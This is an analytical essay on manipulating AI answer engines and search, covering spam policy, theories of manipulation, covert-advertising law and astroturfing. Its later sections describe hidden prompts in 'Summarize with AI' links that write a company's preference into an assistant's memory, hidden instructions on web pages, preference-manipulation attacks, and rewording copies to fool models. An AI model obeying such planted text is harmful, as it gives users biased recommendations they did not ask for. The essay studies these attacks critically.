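At an event in Sydney, Google's Gary Illyes and a colleague went further and warned strongly against buying mentions, according to an account relayed by Search Engine Roundtable (2026). They compared the practice to paid links, which Google's systems detect and ignore, but wouldn't confirm that genuine mentions help. The comparison is imperfect because a website can mark a paid link in its code so that it earns no credit, while there is no equivalent mark for a sentence recommending a weedkiller.

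The larger gap is in the meaning of "manipulate". Google's guide explains how to become more visible, and it recommends, for instance, a distinctive point of view because the AI systems look at a variety of sources. So wanting to appear in answers can't be manipulation. The word must mean wanting to appear by improper means, which the policies mostly identify by example. Rijo adds that Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that would trigger the scaled content rule.

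There is a decent argument for keeping this vague. If Google announced a limit of 500 pages, spammers would stay just under it. The school in Hardt and colleagues' model could set its demand for books at the right level only because it knew what every book cost and what a place was worth. Google doesn't know the equivalent facts about publishers. Vagueness mainly hurts honest publishers, who have to work out for themselves how much optimization is too much.

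### How search consultants find the line

Many of them pay someone to work it out. *Ethics and Professional Intimacy Within the Search Engine Optimisation (SEO) Industry* observes that search optimization is an unregulated trade without recognised ethical standards. Its members answer to clients who want higher rankings and to a search company that may punish them for pursuing those rankings too aggressively. Ivanova (2025), in *Algorithmic Labor As a Game*, describes specialists who are responsible for a site's visibility but must cope with the uncertainty of Google's algorithms.

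Malte Ziewitz of Cornell University did fieldwork among such consultants in the United Kingdom for a paper published in 2019. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises his argument, which starts with the retailer JC Penney. The retailer rose in Google's results before the 2010 holiday season with the help of links from irrelevant pages, and Google lowered its ranking substantially after the New York Times exposed this in 2011. Ziewitz found that much of the consultants' work is less clear-cut than this case, and that they spend much of their time working out what counts as acceptable. He calls this "ethical work" and thinks it is an integral part of dealing with any system that scores people, not just something cheats have to do.

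Kozlowska asks, for example, whether trading links is acceptable when paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than JC Penney. Google's policy partly answers the first question. Paying for a link that passes ranking credit is always a violation, while exchanging links becomes one when it is "excessive" or when partner pages exist only for cross-linking. Two lawn-care bloggers who recommend each other are therefore safe, and a group of two hundred doing the same probably isn't, but a consultant whose client falls between those cases has to guess. The policy has no exemption for small businesses.

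The vocabulary doesn't help much. Jobin and Ziewitz note in *Organic search* (2018) that Google was already calling unpaid results "organic" in its 2010 optimization guide. The word suggests that these results arise on their own, although an industry of consultants works to shape them. In *Interrupting Platforms*, a more recent abstract, Ziewitz argues that these consultants have helped both to maintain and to subvert Google Search, and that their work now extends to chatbots.

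Some practitioners hold that right and wrong in search optimization depend on each platform's guidelines. Search Engine Journal's *Disclaimers from the edge of the ethical rabbit hole* considers this view, then brings up TurboTax, the American tax software, which in 2019 blocked search engines from indexing a page for low-income taxpayers. Google lets any site keep a page out of its index, so the company could follow the guidelines while making a useful page harder to find. Its purpose was open to criticism even if no rule forbade the method.

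A purpose test becomes less reliable as consultants learn what an acceptable purpose looks like. Once they know that Google distrusts unsigned articles that no menu links to, they can add a byline and a menu link. These changes sometimes improve the page, but they can also just disguise why it exists.

### Hidden, mixed and harmless motives

Better detection would help only a little, because the outward signs of a motive are often ambiguous. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, reports that in October Google advised platforms to set alerts for spikes in newly published pages, or for a few users generating a large share of them. Such an alert would flag a spammer, but also three volunteers uploading the results of a national bee count. Someone then has to read the pages, and will probably decide whether they are spam by how good they are.

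Even if we knew everything a publisher was thinking, "primary purpose" would be hard to apply. The botanist who writes a university's lawn guide may want to help gardeners, while the press office that pays for it wants to attract students, and it's unclear whose purpose counts. A more exact test is whether the publisher would have produced the page if it brought no benefit in search, but most useful pages would fail, because hardly anyone writes a guide for strangers unless strangers can find it. Asking whether the publisher wanted to rank above better pages comes closer to what people object to, but most publishers sincerely believe that theirs is the better page.

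The hardest case for the test is a useful page that someone writes only to rank. Imagine that the herbicide maker hires an agronomist to write the best guide to clover on the web, purely to take visitors from the university. In 2022, Fortune reported that Google would act against content "primarily created for ranking well in search engines" and not for the benefit of readers. On a strict reading, that includes the clover guide. Under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition, the guide isn't spam, because it deserves a high ranking. Their answer seems better, because removing the guide to punish the company's motive would also deprive gardeners of useful information.

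They also describe a case in which purpose does matter. A "honey pot" is a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, that attract links from other sites and pass the benefit to spam pages through hidden links. A search engine can keep the documentation and ignore the hidden links, but only if it recognizes that the pages are part of a plan to promote spam.

Good motives don't guarantee good pages either. A volunteer who believes that salt is a safe weedkiller might post the advice on forty forums so that engines will find it. The posts would mislead gardeners as much as if a salt company had paid for them. In *Disinformation optimised*, Bradshaw (2019) studied 29 junk news sites and found that search optimization did more than paid advertising to make them discoverable. Some of the people behind such sites may believe what they publish, but that wouldn't make the sites more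 reliable.

So purpose is a poor guide to how much prominence a page should get, but it is more useful for deciding what to do about the publisher. A search engine can cancel the effect of a link farm whatever the reason it was built, just as it ignores links marked as paid. Punishing the whole site is riskier, because the 100 department pages and the 100 helper pages look identical from outside, and an innocent university would lose its readers if the engine made a mistake. Rijo notes that when Google's staff penalise a site by hand, they send a written notice and the site can ask for reconsideration, but Google's automated spam system demotes sites without notice. If a penalty rests on intent, the publisher should at least have a chance to explain.

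### From rankings to answers

Some of this applies to answer engines with little change. Google's rule on hidden text already fits white text on a white background that contains instructions for a language model, because it is as useless to a gardener as hidden keywords. As with link farms, if an engine treats several pages that praise the same weedkiller as separate recommendations, one company can write them all. A language model makes those pages cheaper to produce than a link farm's helper pages were.

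The distinction between writing for readers and writing for machines works less well for AI answers. In ordinary search, even a page that ranked highly through a trick was still judged by the people who visited it, which is why Google can tell publishers to consider whether visitors would be satisfied. But readers rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. A wildlife charity that wants gardeners to know about the harm to bees therefore has to get its point into the answer itself. Writing with the engine in mind is an ordinary part of trying to inform people, so it is much weaker evidence of spam than it used to be.

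Penalties are also harder to target. Google can demote a page that benefits from a link farm, but a planted mention benefits a brand and appears on someone else's forum or blog. Demoting the forum would hurt everyone who uses it, and penalising the brand would give its rivals a reason to plant clumsy praise in its name. Ignoring the mention avoids both problems, provided the engine can recognise it.

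Google's policies only determine who may appear in Google Search, so a publisher who cares only about ChatGPT or Perplexity has less reason to follow them. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT mostly retrieves pages that don't rank well on Google, so a page that Google demotes may still appear in answers elsewhere.

An answer engine does have one advantage over PageRank, because it reads the text and may detect when a recommendation is self-serving. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by Ray, a search consultant, based on 100 queries about business software. She looked at "best of" lists in which a company had ranked its own product first. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left the company out of the recommendation 83% of the time. Some of those products might not have earned a recommendation anyway, and Ray's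 business includes helping companies that Google has penalised. Still, the figure is consistent with an engine that uses a page for information without adopting the company's ranking of itself. The motive is visible in such cases because the company's name is on the page. It would be harder to detect if the herbicide maker published the same list under a gardening blogger's name.

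## The disclosure test: who is deceived, the AI or its user?

A herbicide maker could publish a list of the ten best weedkillers under a gardening blogger's name. The list might be accurate, useful and no more self-interested than the company's own product page. The problem, if there is one, is that readers can't tell whose list it is. Under a disclosure test, people may try to influence an answer as long as those who rely on it can find out who is trying to influence it and what they stand to gain. Whether hiding that interest amounts to manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation and on who the victim is, since the list now reaches many gardeners only through an answer engine.

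### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

An influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defines manipulation as "hidden influence", which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Subliminal advertising would fit this definition if it worked as people imagine. The definition excludes nagging and guilt trips because they are hard to overlook, though most people call them manipulative. Other accounts don't require secrecy. Moti Gorin, for example, describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

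The trickery account goes back to work such as *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996), which argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Claudia Mills similarly describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The trickery account fits Shakespeare's Iago but has trouble with peer pressure, which can work without fooling anyone.

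On the third account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug mainly to avoid upsetting the doctor. Few philosophers think all manipulation works like this. Some define it as either trickery or pressure, and others, including Shlomo Cohen, deny that any definition covers every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it often matters more to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. In complaints about answer engines, that feature is usually concealment.

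### Can anyone manipulate a model?

The pressure account hardly applies to a model, which has no friendship to lose over a recommendation. The trickery account applies only if a model has beliefs or something like them. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese GEO trade, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology objects to the popular term "brainwashing". He says that models mostly don't form beliefs as people do, but that prepared material can keep steering what they generate. He compares this to giving the model a reference room that someone has already doctored.

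Gorin's version requires less, because it applies whether or not the model believes anything. An engine's choice of weedkiller is supposed to depend on which product suits the gardener. If a piece of text changes the choice without bearing on that question, the choice no longer tracks reasons. In this loose but useful sense, a model can be manipulated.

The usual explanations of why manipulation is wrong apply much less well to an AI. They appeal to harm, lost autonomy, or the insult of treating a person as a device. Cohen thinks that calling an influence manipulation involves seeing it as operating someone like a mechanism. Operating software that way is not obviously insulting. Manipulating an AI may be like a grocer tampering with the scales, which wrongs the customers rather than the scales, and perhaps also wrongs honest grocers nearby.

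The influence reaches the gardener indirectly, but this isn't much of an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Joel Rudinow's example of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. The man deceives the intermediary but not the person at the end of the chain. With an answer engine, the intermediary may have no beliefs to corrupt, but the user ends up believing something false. This is closer to Iago planting a handkerchief to mislead Othello, and people don't think better of Iago for misleading him indirectly.

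### The argument and its premises

The case against undisclosed influence on answers can be put as a short argument:

1. A user takes the answer as the engine's fair reading of the evidence.
2. A hidden interest has shaped that evidence.
3. The user would trust the answer less after learning this.
4. So someone has manipulated the user, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

Wen and colleagues support the first premise with research from as early as 1997 in which people over-trusted automated systems. The evidence on AI search is more mixed, since participants in the large US experiment described earlier trusted it less, on average, than traditional search. But the premise doesn't require users to trust AI search much. A gardener may think that an engine often gets things wrong and still assume that no one has paid for its mistakes. The premise fails only for users who already regard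 the answers as advertising.

The second premise should require that the interest changed the answer. If one source in ten is a paid article that agrees with the other nine, the engine would probably have given the same answer without it. In that case, the herbicide maker tried to influence the gardener but failed. Outsiders can rarely establish whether the interest changed the answer.

An influence isn't manipulation just because it is hidden. Users don't see the reranker or the order in which the model receives its sources, though both affect the answer. If every hidden influence were manipulation, every answer engine would always be manipulating all its users. The paid list differs because someone with a stake in the answer arranged it, and because knowing this would matter to the user.

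The third premise has some empirical support. Wen and colleagues mention studies in which disclosing sponsorship made content seem less credible. They raise this as a possible objection to labels, because the loss of trust may have little to do with whether the content is true. A herbicide maker could argue that keeping quiet about its sponsorship protects an accurate article from prejudice.

The maker is partly right, because some facts would lower a reader's trust without giving any reason for doubt. A gardener might trust a lawn guide less after learning that its author is foreign, but an author who doesn't mention her nationality isn't manipulating anyone. The premise should say that the user would have *good reason* to trust the answer less.

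Payment does give a good reason, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a spray is equally likely to be good or poor, and an independent blogger recommends 80% of good sprays and 20% of poor ones. A reader who sees a recommendation should then be 80% confident that the spray is good:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

A paid blogger recommends the spray either way, so the recommendation is not evidence and the reader should stay at 50%. A reader who mistakes the blogger for an independent one ends up 30 points too confident, even if the blogger wrote nothing false. If the article also reports a field trial that readers can check, the trial is still evidence no matter who paid for it, although a paid writer may have left out less favorable trials.

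With these repairs, the conclusion mostly follows on the trickery account. The user has a false belief about where the recommendation came from, and the maker relies on that belief. Even if each sentence is true, that doesn't correct the user's false belief.

Intent remains a difficulty. In *GEOHUNTER*, a study of a Chinese network that publishes paid articles, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a brand may buy distribution without knowing how its agency carries it out. Such a client isn't a manipulator on accounts of manipulation that require an intention to mislead. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others by aiming to get them to do what he or she wants while being reckless about the means. Her view seems more plausible here, because otherwise a company could avoid the charge by choosing not to ask its agency any questions.

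The conclusion also leaves open whether the manipulation is wrong on balance. Suppose a wildlife charity hides an instruction in its website that makes engines mention the harm a spray does to bees. The harm is real, and most gardeners would want to know about it. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrong, and saving bees might do so. But the charity could have made the same point on a signed page, which weakens the excuse.

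### Three replies on behalf of the publisher

All publishers have interests, as one might point out in its own defense. Universities want students and newspapers want subscribers, so no engine ever works from disinterested evidence. But the reader of a university's lawn guide can see that a university wrote it and allow for that. And the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make any particular influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a passenger on a packed subway car who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. He was going to bump into someone anyway, but that hardly excuses bumping his rival on purpose.

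Another reply is that readers expect promotion and discount it. Some do, but without labels they have to discount everything. If readers in the example know that half the bloggers are paid but can't tell which, a recommendation should leave them 60% confident:

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6

The paid blogger still gains 10 points, while the independent one, whose word should be worth 80%, loses 20 points. Wary readers reduce the harm to themselves partly at the expense of honest reviewers. Wen and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which firms that hide their motives do better than firms that advertise openly, so more firms hide their motives.

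The third reply is that some users wouldn't care who paid for a recommendation. A gardener who wants any spray that works by Saturday may be one of them. If so, the third premise is false for her, and it seems that nobody has manipulated her. But the publisher can't choose which users an engine will answer. A company that hides its role from everyone is at least reckless towards the users who would care, and it would have had little reason to hide its role if nobody cared.

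### From hidden commands to signed pages

Cases differ in what they conceal, and the most extreme conceal that any influence took place. These use hidden instructions to the AI, such as the prompts that companies put behind "Summarize with AI" links. Microsoft (2026) calls this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The prompts contained both a request for a summary and an instruction for the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

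Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. If the instruction gets into those notes, the assistant treats it as the user's own preference and may give a biased recommendation weeks later. The company has in effect forged a request from its customer. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers have posted there.

All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. Their success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding such links. Even so, this is the easiest case to condemn, because hardly anyone would knowingly accept such an instruction.

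Text tuned to sway a model's ranking is harder to classify, since it can be visible on the page. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr called such methods "preference manipulation attacks" and showed on Bing and Perplexity that carefully written web content could make a model favour one product over its rivals. As Wen and colleagues observe, the experiment used dummy websites and restricted the engines to a limited domain, so it didn't test whether an engine would find such pages on its own. Nestaas and colleagues also describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller gains by attacking, but if all of them do, the answers get worse for everyone.

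This text conceals its function. A shopper who opened the page might see only enthusiastic prose, as with the product descriptions that moved to the top of rankings after being rewritten, although the specifications hadn't changed. Disclosure wouldn't necessarily help, because a seller could state at the foot of the page that the text was written to sway AI rankings, and the ranking might still shift. The objection here is that the engine's choice no longer depends on the product, and that objection is closer to the quality test than to the disclosure test.

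The disclosure test is most useful for unlabelled placements, meaning articles that someone publishes to promote a paying client. The page is visible and may be accurate, but the reader can't see who paid for it. On March 15, 2026, China's state broadcaster devoted part of its annual consumer-rights show to this trade. CGTN (2026) reported that GEO firms were publishing large volumes of promotional articles, which could turn misleading advertisements into what looked like authoritative "standard answers". According to Beijing Youth Daily, the examples included a nonexistent smart bracelet and invented experts presented as doctors at leading hospitals. Inaccuracy alone is reason enough to object to these examples. The herbicide maker's twenty articles under other people's names were accurate, so the quality test gave no reason to object to them, but the argument above does.

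A former employee who anonymously posts the herbicide maker's unpublished data on bees also hides their identity. But readers can see that they don't know who the author is, and can decide how sceptical to be. A false byline prevents them from making that judgement by misleading them about who wrote the text.

Openly signed advocacy doesn't hide who is behind it. A charity's page against spraying may be one-sided, but the charity's logo is at the top, so the page passes the disclosure test, at least for people who open it.

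### Covert advertising in law

Advertising law in the United States, the European Union and China already reflects much of this argument. In all three, hiding a commercial interest can be an offence even if the advertisement is accurate.

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. It also prohibits a business from presenting a website it controls as a source of independent opinions about products that include its own. This would apply to a herbicide maker that secretly ran a "best weedkillers" site. Those who knowingly violate the rule can face civil penalties.

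A real blogger who has used the spray and takes money to praise it isn't necessarily covered by that rule. Under the FTC's separate Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, an endorser should disclose a connection to the seller if it might affect the endorsement's credibility and the audience wouldn't reasonably expect it. The guides therefore include versions of the third premise and of the reply that readers expect promotion. They also cover the user who doesn't care, since disclosure is due when a significant minority of the audience doesn't understand or expect the connection. But the guides aren't binding rules, so the FTC would still have to show that the practice was deceptive.

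The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including paying for promotion in editorial content without making that clear to the consumer, falsely posing as a consumer, and commissioning fake reviews. A 2019 amendment added showing search results without clearly disclosing advertising or payment for a higher ranking. This last item seems not to cover most placements, because the herbicide maker pays an agency or a blogger, not the company that runs the engine.

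China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to identify advertising. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2024 enforcement guide applies this requirement to online content that promotes goods or services without an advertising label. They conclude that under this standard an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising "even if accurate", but acknowledge that whether it is manipulation depends on the standard applied.

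The Cyberspace Administration of China also addressed GEO in a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, announced on April 30, 2026. GMT8 Press' English version of the notice, *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists "malicious marketing" using GEO as a form of AI data poisoning, alongside tampering with training data and forging authoritative data. The notice also criticizes AI services for failing to cross-check the sources they cite and for leaving reference links unmarked. The word "malicious" suggests that the regulator accepts some GEO as legitimate, but the notice doesn't explain what makes GEO malicious.

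Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, but it is unclear how much of the campaign was directed at GEO placements. The regulator's bulletin on this second phase, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), doesn't mention GEO. Its cases concern such things as faked disaster scenes, impersonation and software-run accounts that imitate real people. Tang and colleagues write that the bulletin named malicious GEO marketing, but that wording comes from the April notice.

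In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the broadcast had not ended the trade and had made more people aware of it. Some vendors had stopped offering to make models recommend a product and now sold "source management" or improvements in how accurately models understood a brand. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) reports that by October China also had voluntary GEO standards covering visibility metrics, contracts, pricing and manipulation.

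These laws leave two gaps. They mainly concern commerce, so they would largely not apply to a charity that pays for unsigned articles against spraying. Most of their disclosure duties are also designed for advertisements that the consumer sees.

### How a summary loses the label

Suppose a gardening magazine runs an article for the herbicide maker with "Sponsored" printed at the top, as the law requires. An engine may pass only the best-matching passage to its model, and that passage may not include the label. The label may be an image, or a mark in the page's code that the engine strips out along with the menus. Even if the label reaches the model, the model may drop it when condensing the page into a sentence or two. The gardener then reads, without the label, that one spray clears most dandelions, and sees a link to a respected magazine.

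An honest advertisement has become covert without anyone deciding to deceive. The gardener is in the same position as if the label had never existed, but the maker and the magazine did what the law required, and the engine's operator has no stake in the spray. It seems more accurate to say that the gardener was misled than manipulated. Michael Klenk might disagree. He thinks people manipulate others when they influence them without caring whether their method reveals reasons to them, and an operator that knows its product drops labels and does nothing about it comes close to that.

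Wen and colleagues propose that engines add a label to the answer itself when a source the model received, or one the answer cites for a key claim, shows clear commercial signals, such as affiliate links, sponsorship marks in a page's code or structured data about funding. They would rather miss some cases than label pages wrongly, and they want the label to say that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim false. They also call on policymakers to clarify that undisclosed commercial influence in an AI answer can be deceptive marketing.

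This would restore labels that a summary had dropped. But most of the signals appear only where publishers have chosen to disclose. If 10 of 100 paid articles carry a sponsorship mark, the engine will label those 10, and the other 90 may look more independent than before because they have no label. Wen and colleagues propose that engines demote or exclude sources of undisclosed influence, which would correct the incentive not to disclose if engines could find those sources.

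A simpler step would be for the answer to say who is making each claim, as in "the manufacturer reports" or "a wildlife charity argues". This would give readers most of the information they need when pages are signed by their real authors. But the engine would attribute each of the herbicide maker's twenty articles to the wrong person, and the gardener would read that twenty people recommend the same spray.

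## The independence test: astroturfing and the appearance of many voices

Together, the herbicide maker's twenty articles suggest that twenty people separately came to like the spray, though no single article says so. This impression may sway a gardener more than anything the articles say about dandelions. An independence test checks whether a claim's apparent supporters are really separate, whatever their motives and however accurate their pages. It can catch cases that the other tests miss, such as a volunteer who uses forty invented accounts to post that clover feeds bees. The posts are accurate, and the volunteer means well and has no payment to disclose, but readers see forty people recommending clover when there is only one.

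### Five sources, or one source five times

Agreement is persuasive because people working independently are unlikely to all make the same mistake. For five people to believe a false claim after looking into it separately, all five must have gone wrong in the same direction, but if four of them copied the fifth, only one person had to go wrong.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new spray is harmless to bees, which is odds of 1 to 9. Five websites then say that it is harmless. Each is three times likelier to say so if it is true than if it is false (60% against 20%, for instance). If the websites are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 3:

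1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/9 = 27

The odds are now 27 to 1, or 96%. But if four of the sites copied the fifth without checking, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so each of them multiplies the odds by 1:

1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/3

That is 1 to 3, or 25%. A gardener who mistakes the copies for independent sources ends up 71 points too confident.

Sources are independent, in the narrow sense used here, if knowing what one wrote doesn't help us predict what another wrote once we know whether the claim is true. Good sources will still often agree, because the same facts influence all of them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has read its audited accounts, one has payment data from its banks, and one has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction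 with different, detailed arguments, but all three took it from one credit-rating report. Bara proves that no method that looks only at the analysts' reports can always distinguish these situations, because the same text can come from either.

Most real sources fall somewhere between the two. Ten lawn bloggers might each try the spray but follow the same handbook when counting dead bees, so their errors lean the same way. Suppose each of n sources makes an estimate whose error has variance v, and the errors of any two sources have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent sources would have a variance of v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of sources:

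m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, ten sources count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred count as 1.98, and the count never reaches 2, because the limit is 1/r. Ten independent websites would move the gardener's odds from 1:9 to 6,561:1, while 1.8 would, as a rough guide, leave them just short of even. Bara recounts a similar result about juries, which Dietrich and List published in 2004. If all the jurors rely on the same misleading evidence, adding more jurors doesn't bring the verdict closer to the truth.

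*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to Clemen and Winkler. The formula assumes normally distributed errors of equal size and an equal correlation between every pair. For yes-or-no claims, it slightly overestimates how many independent reports the agreeing ones are equivalent to. In the paper's simulations, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were equivalent to 1.70 independent ones, while the formula gives 1.88.

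Copies can also outweigh better evidence. Suppose a reader finds one university's trial and the maker's twenty identical articles, and the university and the maker are equally reliable. A reader who weighs the two equally has two independent sources. The nineteen extra articles add no information, but a reader who averages all 21 pages gives the maker twenty times the university's weight, and the result is only as reliable as 1.1 independent sources.

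### How people and models count copies

People are bad at accounting for shared sources. In experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, cited by Bara, participants systematically counted information from a common source more than once.

Some language models are also more likely to accept a claim when several outlets repeat it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, backed by one or more news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, called the claim true 6% of the time when given one report and 71% of the time when given three identical reprints from different outlets. For Microsoft's phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. Both models accepted the claim less often with ten copies than with three. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made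 little difference to either model's answers.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, accepting none of the lies when it was included. Without the note, the model accepted 76% of lies backed by three identical copies and every lie backed by three differently worded reports. So someone who wants copies to pass for independent confirmation has good reason to reword them.

Repetition can also offset a source's poor reputation. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repetition with no speakers attached can put as much pressure on a model as several distinct speakers.

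The evidence is mixed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it covers strongly discount exact repetitions. When Shao and colleagues told models exactly how a set of reports depended on one another and asked for a probability, two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, weighed the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, counted three reports that could not have disagreed as 2.9 independent reports, when the right answer was 1. But web pages seldom show who copied whom, and when they don't, even a model that does the arithmetic perfectly has to guess r.

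### Inside astroturfing campaigns

Astroturfing is a coordinated campaign disguised as the independent views of unconnected people. The name, usually credited to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, comes from a brand of artificial grass and plays on "grassroots". The organisers hide their role, so most of what researchers know comes from leaks, court cases and the accounts that platforms expose. As the Weizenbaum Institute points out, nobody can study the campaigns that escaped detection.

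The most detailed leak came from Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 468,000 people. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from its Internet Propaganda Office. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identified 43,757 social media posts in the emails that workers had sent in to claim credit for completing their assignments. People in China call such workers the "50-cent party" because they are rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents a post, but the paper found no evidence of such payments. More than 200 government agencies had produced 99.3% of the posts, mostly through their ordinary staff.

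In a random sample of 200 of the leaked posts, none argued with the government's critics, although journalists, academics and other social media users had generally assumed that these workers did so. About 80% of all the leaked posts were what King and colleagues call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The posts came in bursts. On the day of deadly riots in the Xinjiang region, for example, the district reported creating hundreds of posts about local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people when they might gather and protest.

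Their best-known figure, 448 million such posts a year across China, is much less certain than these findings, because they extrapolated it from the one district by assuming that officials elsewhere post at a similar rate per internet user. They also couldn't measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

A fact-checker may find little to correct in a tribute to martyrs, but thousands of tributes on the same day can mislead readers into thinking that thousands of citizens felt moved to write them.

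In a second case with evidence from inside the campaign, South Korea's secret service tried to influence the 2012 presidential election through Twitter. Investigators took the account names from agents' laptops. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, used this campaign to look for traces of central direction. They argue that an organiser wants posts that look spontaneous and varied, but hired staff don't share the cause and can't be watched all day, so they save effort by pasting the same text into several accounts.

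In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) then tried the idea on a larger scale. They collected 46 campaigns, nearly all exposed by Twitter, and analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both posted the same message, or repeatedly shared someone else's, within a minute of each other. On average this caught 74% of a campaign's accounts. For the Russian operation aimed at the United States, it caught more than 80%, but also flagged about 1% of ordinary American users who tweeted equally often. The campaigns they examined also tweeted during office hours and went quiet on the weekend of whichever country was running them.

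Twitter might have originally found these accounts by similar means, which would make the method look better than it is. The South Korean campaign is a partial safeguard against this, since its accounts came from laptops.

Schoch and colleagues also looked at a German campaign in which influencers and ordinary users posted personal messages urging others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The participants coordinated openly to some degree, but they posted identical messages at the same moment no more often than random users did. But Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, found that some of the posting by members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament resembled that of covert campaigns. Schoch and colleagues object that teams of staff often run politicians' accounts, so these are a poor stand-in for ordinary citizens.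 This is true, but it also shows that the method detects central direction rather than deception, since a press team that posts for several politicians at once is centrally directed but deceives nobody.

These traces depend on people taking shortcuts and working regular hours. A language model can write a thousand differently worded posts about as easily as one, at any hour, and give each account a consistent life story. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) describes astroturfing as the labour of making profiles seem authentic and messages seem sincere. AI greatly reduces that labour. In a test by Metales and colleagues, software that matches similar texts recognised 92% of lightly edited news reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. The 74% probably would not hold for software-run accounts like those in the Chinese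 regulator's cases.

### Do the comments work?

Experiments suggest that astroturfed comments can change what readers think other people believe. In *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl showed people forged pro-Russian comments on subjects such as the manipulation of the 2016 US election. A few comments were enough to shift readers' impressions of public opinion in the intended direction. In a related experiment with 2,353 people, *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) examined readers' own opinions and how certain they were of them. As their title indicates, they found the comments' potential to persuade disconcerting.

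Zerback and Töpfl also tested three kinds of advance warning. Only the one that rebutted the same arguments the forged comments later made protected readers, and only for a short time. Such a warning is hard to give in practice because it requires knowing what the campaign will say. Boman (2023) reports a more hopeful result in *Protecting Against Disinformation*. In an experiment with 534 people on astroturf attacks against companies, advance warnings worked better than the common advice not to respond. The two results are compatible, since a warning can work better than silence and still wear off.

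A false impression of public opinion matters more when the question is about opinion itself. If someone asks whether gardeners like a spray, the answer depends mostly on how many gardeners are satisfied with it, so forged comments directly falsify the answer. Whether the spray kills bees doesn't depend on how many people say so, and a reader who finds a good field trial can ignore the comments. Answer engines get many questions about opinion because people ask them what others recommend.

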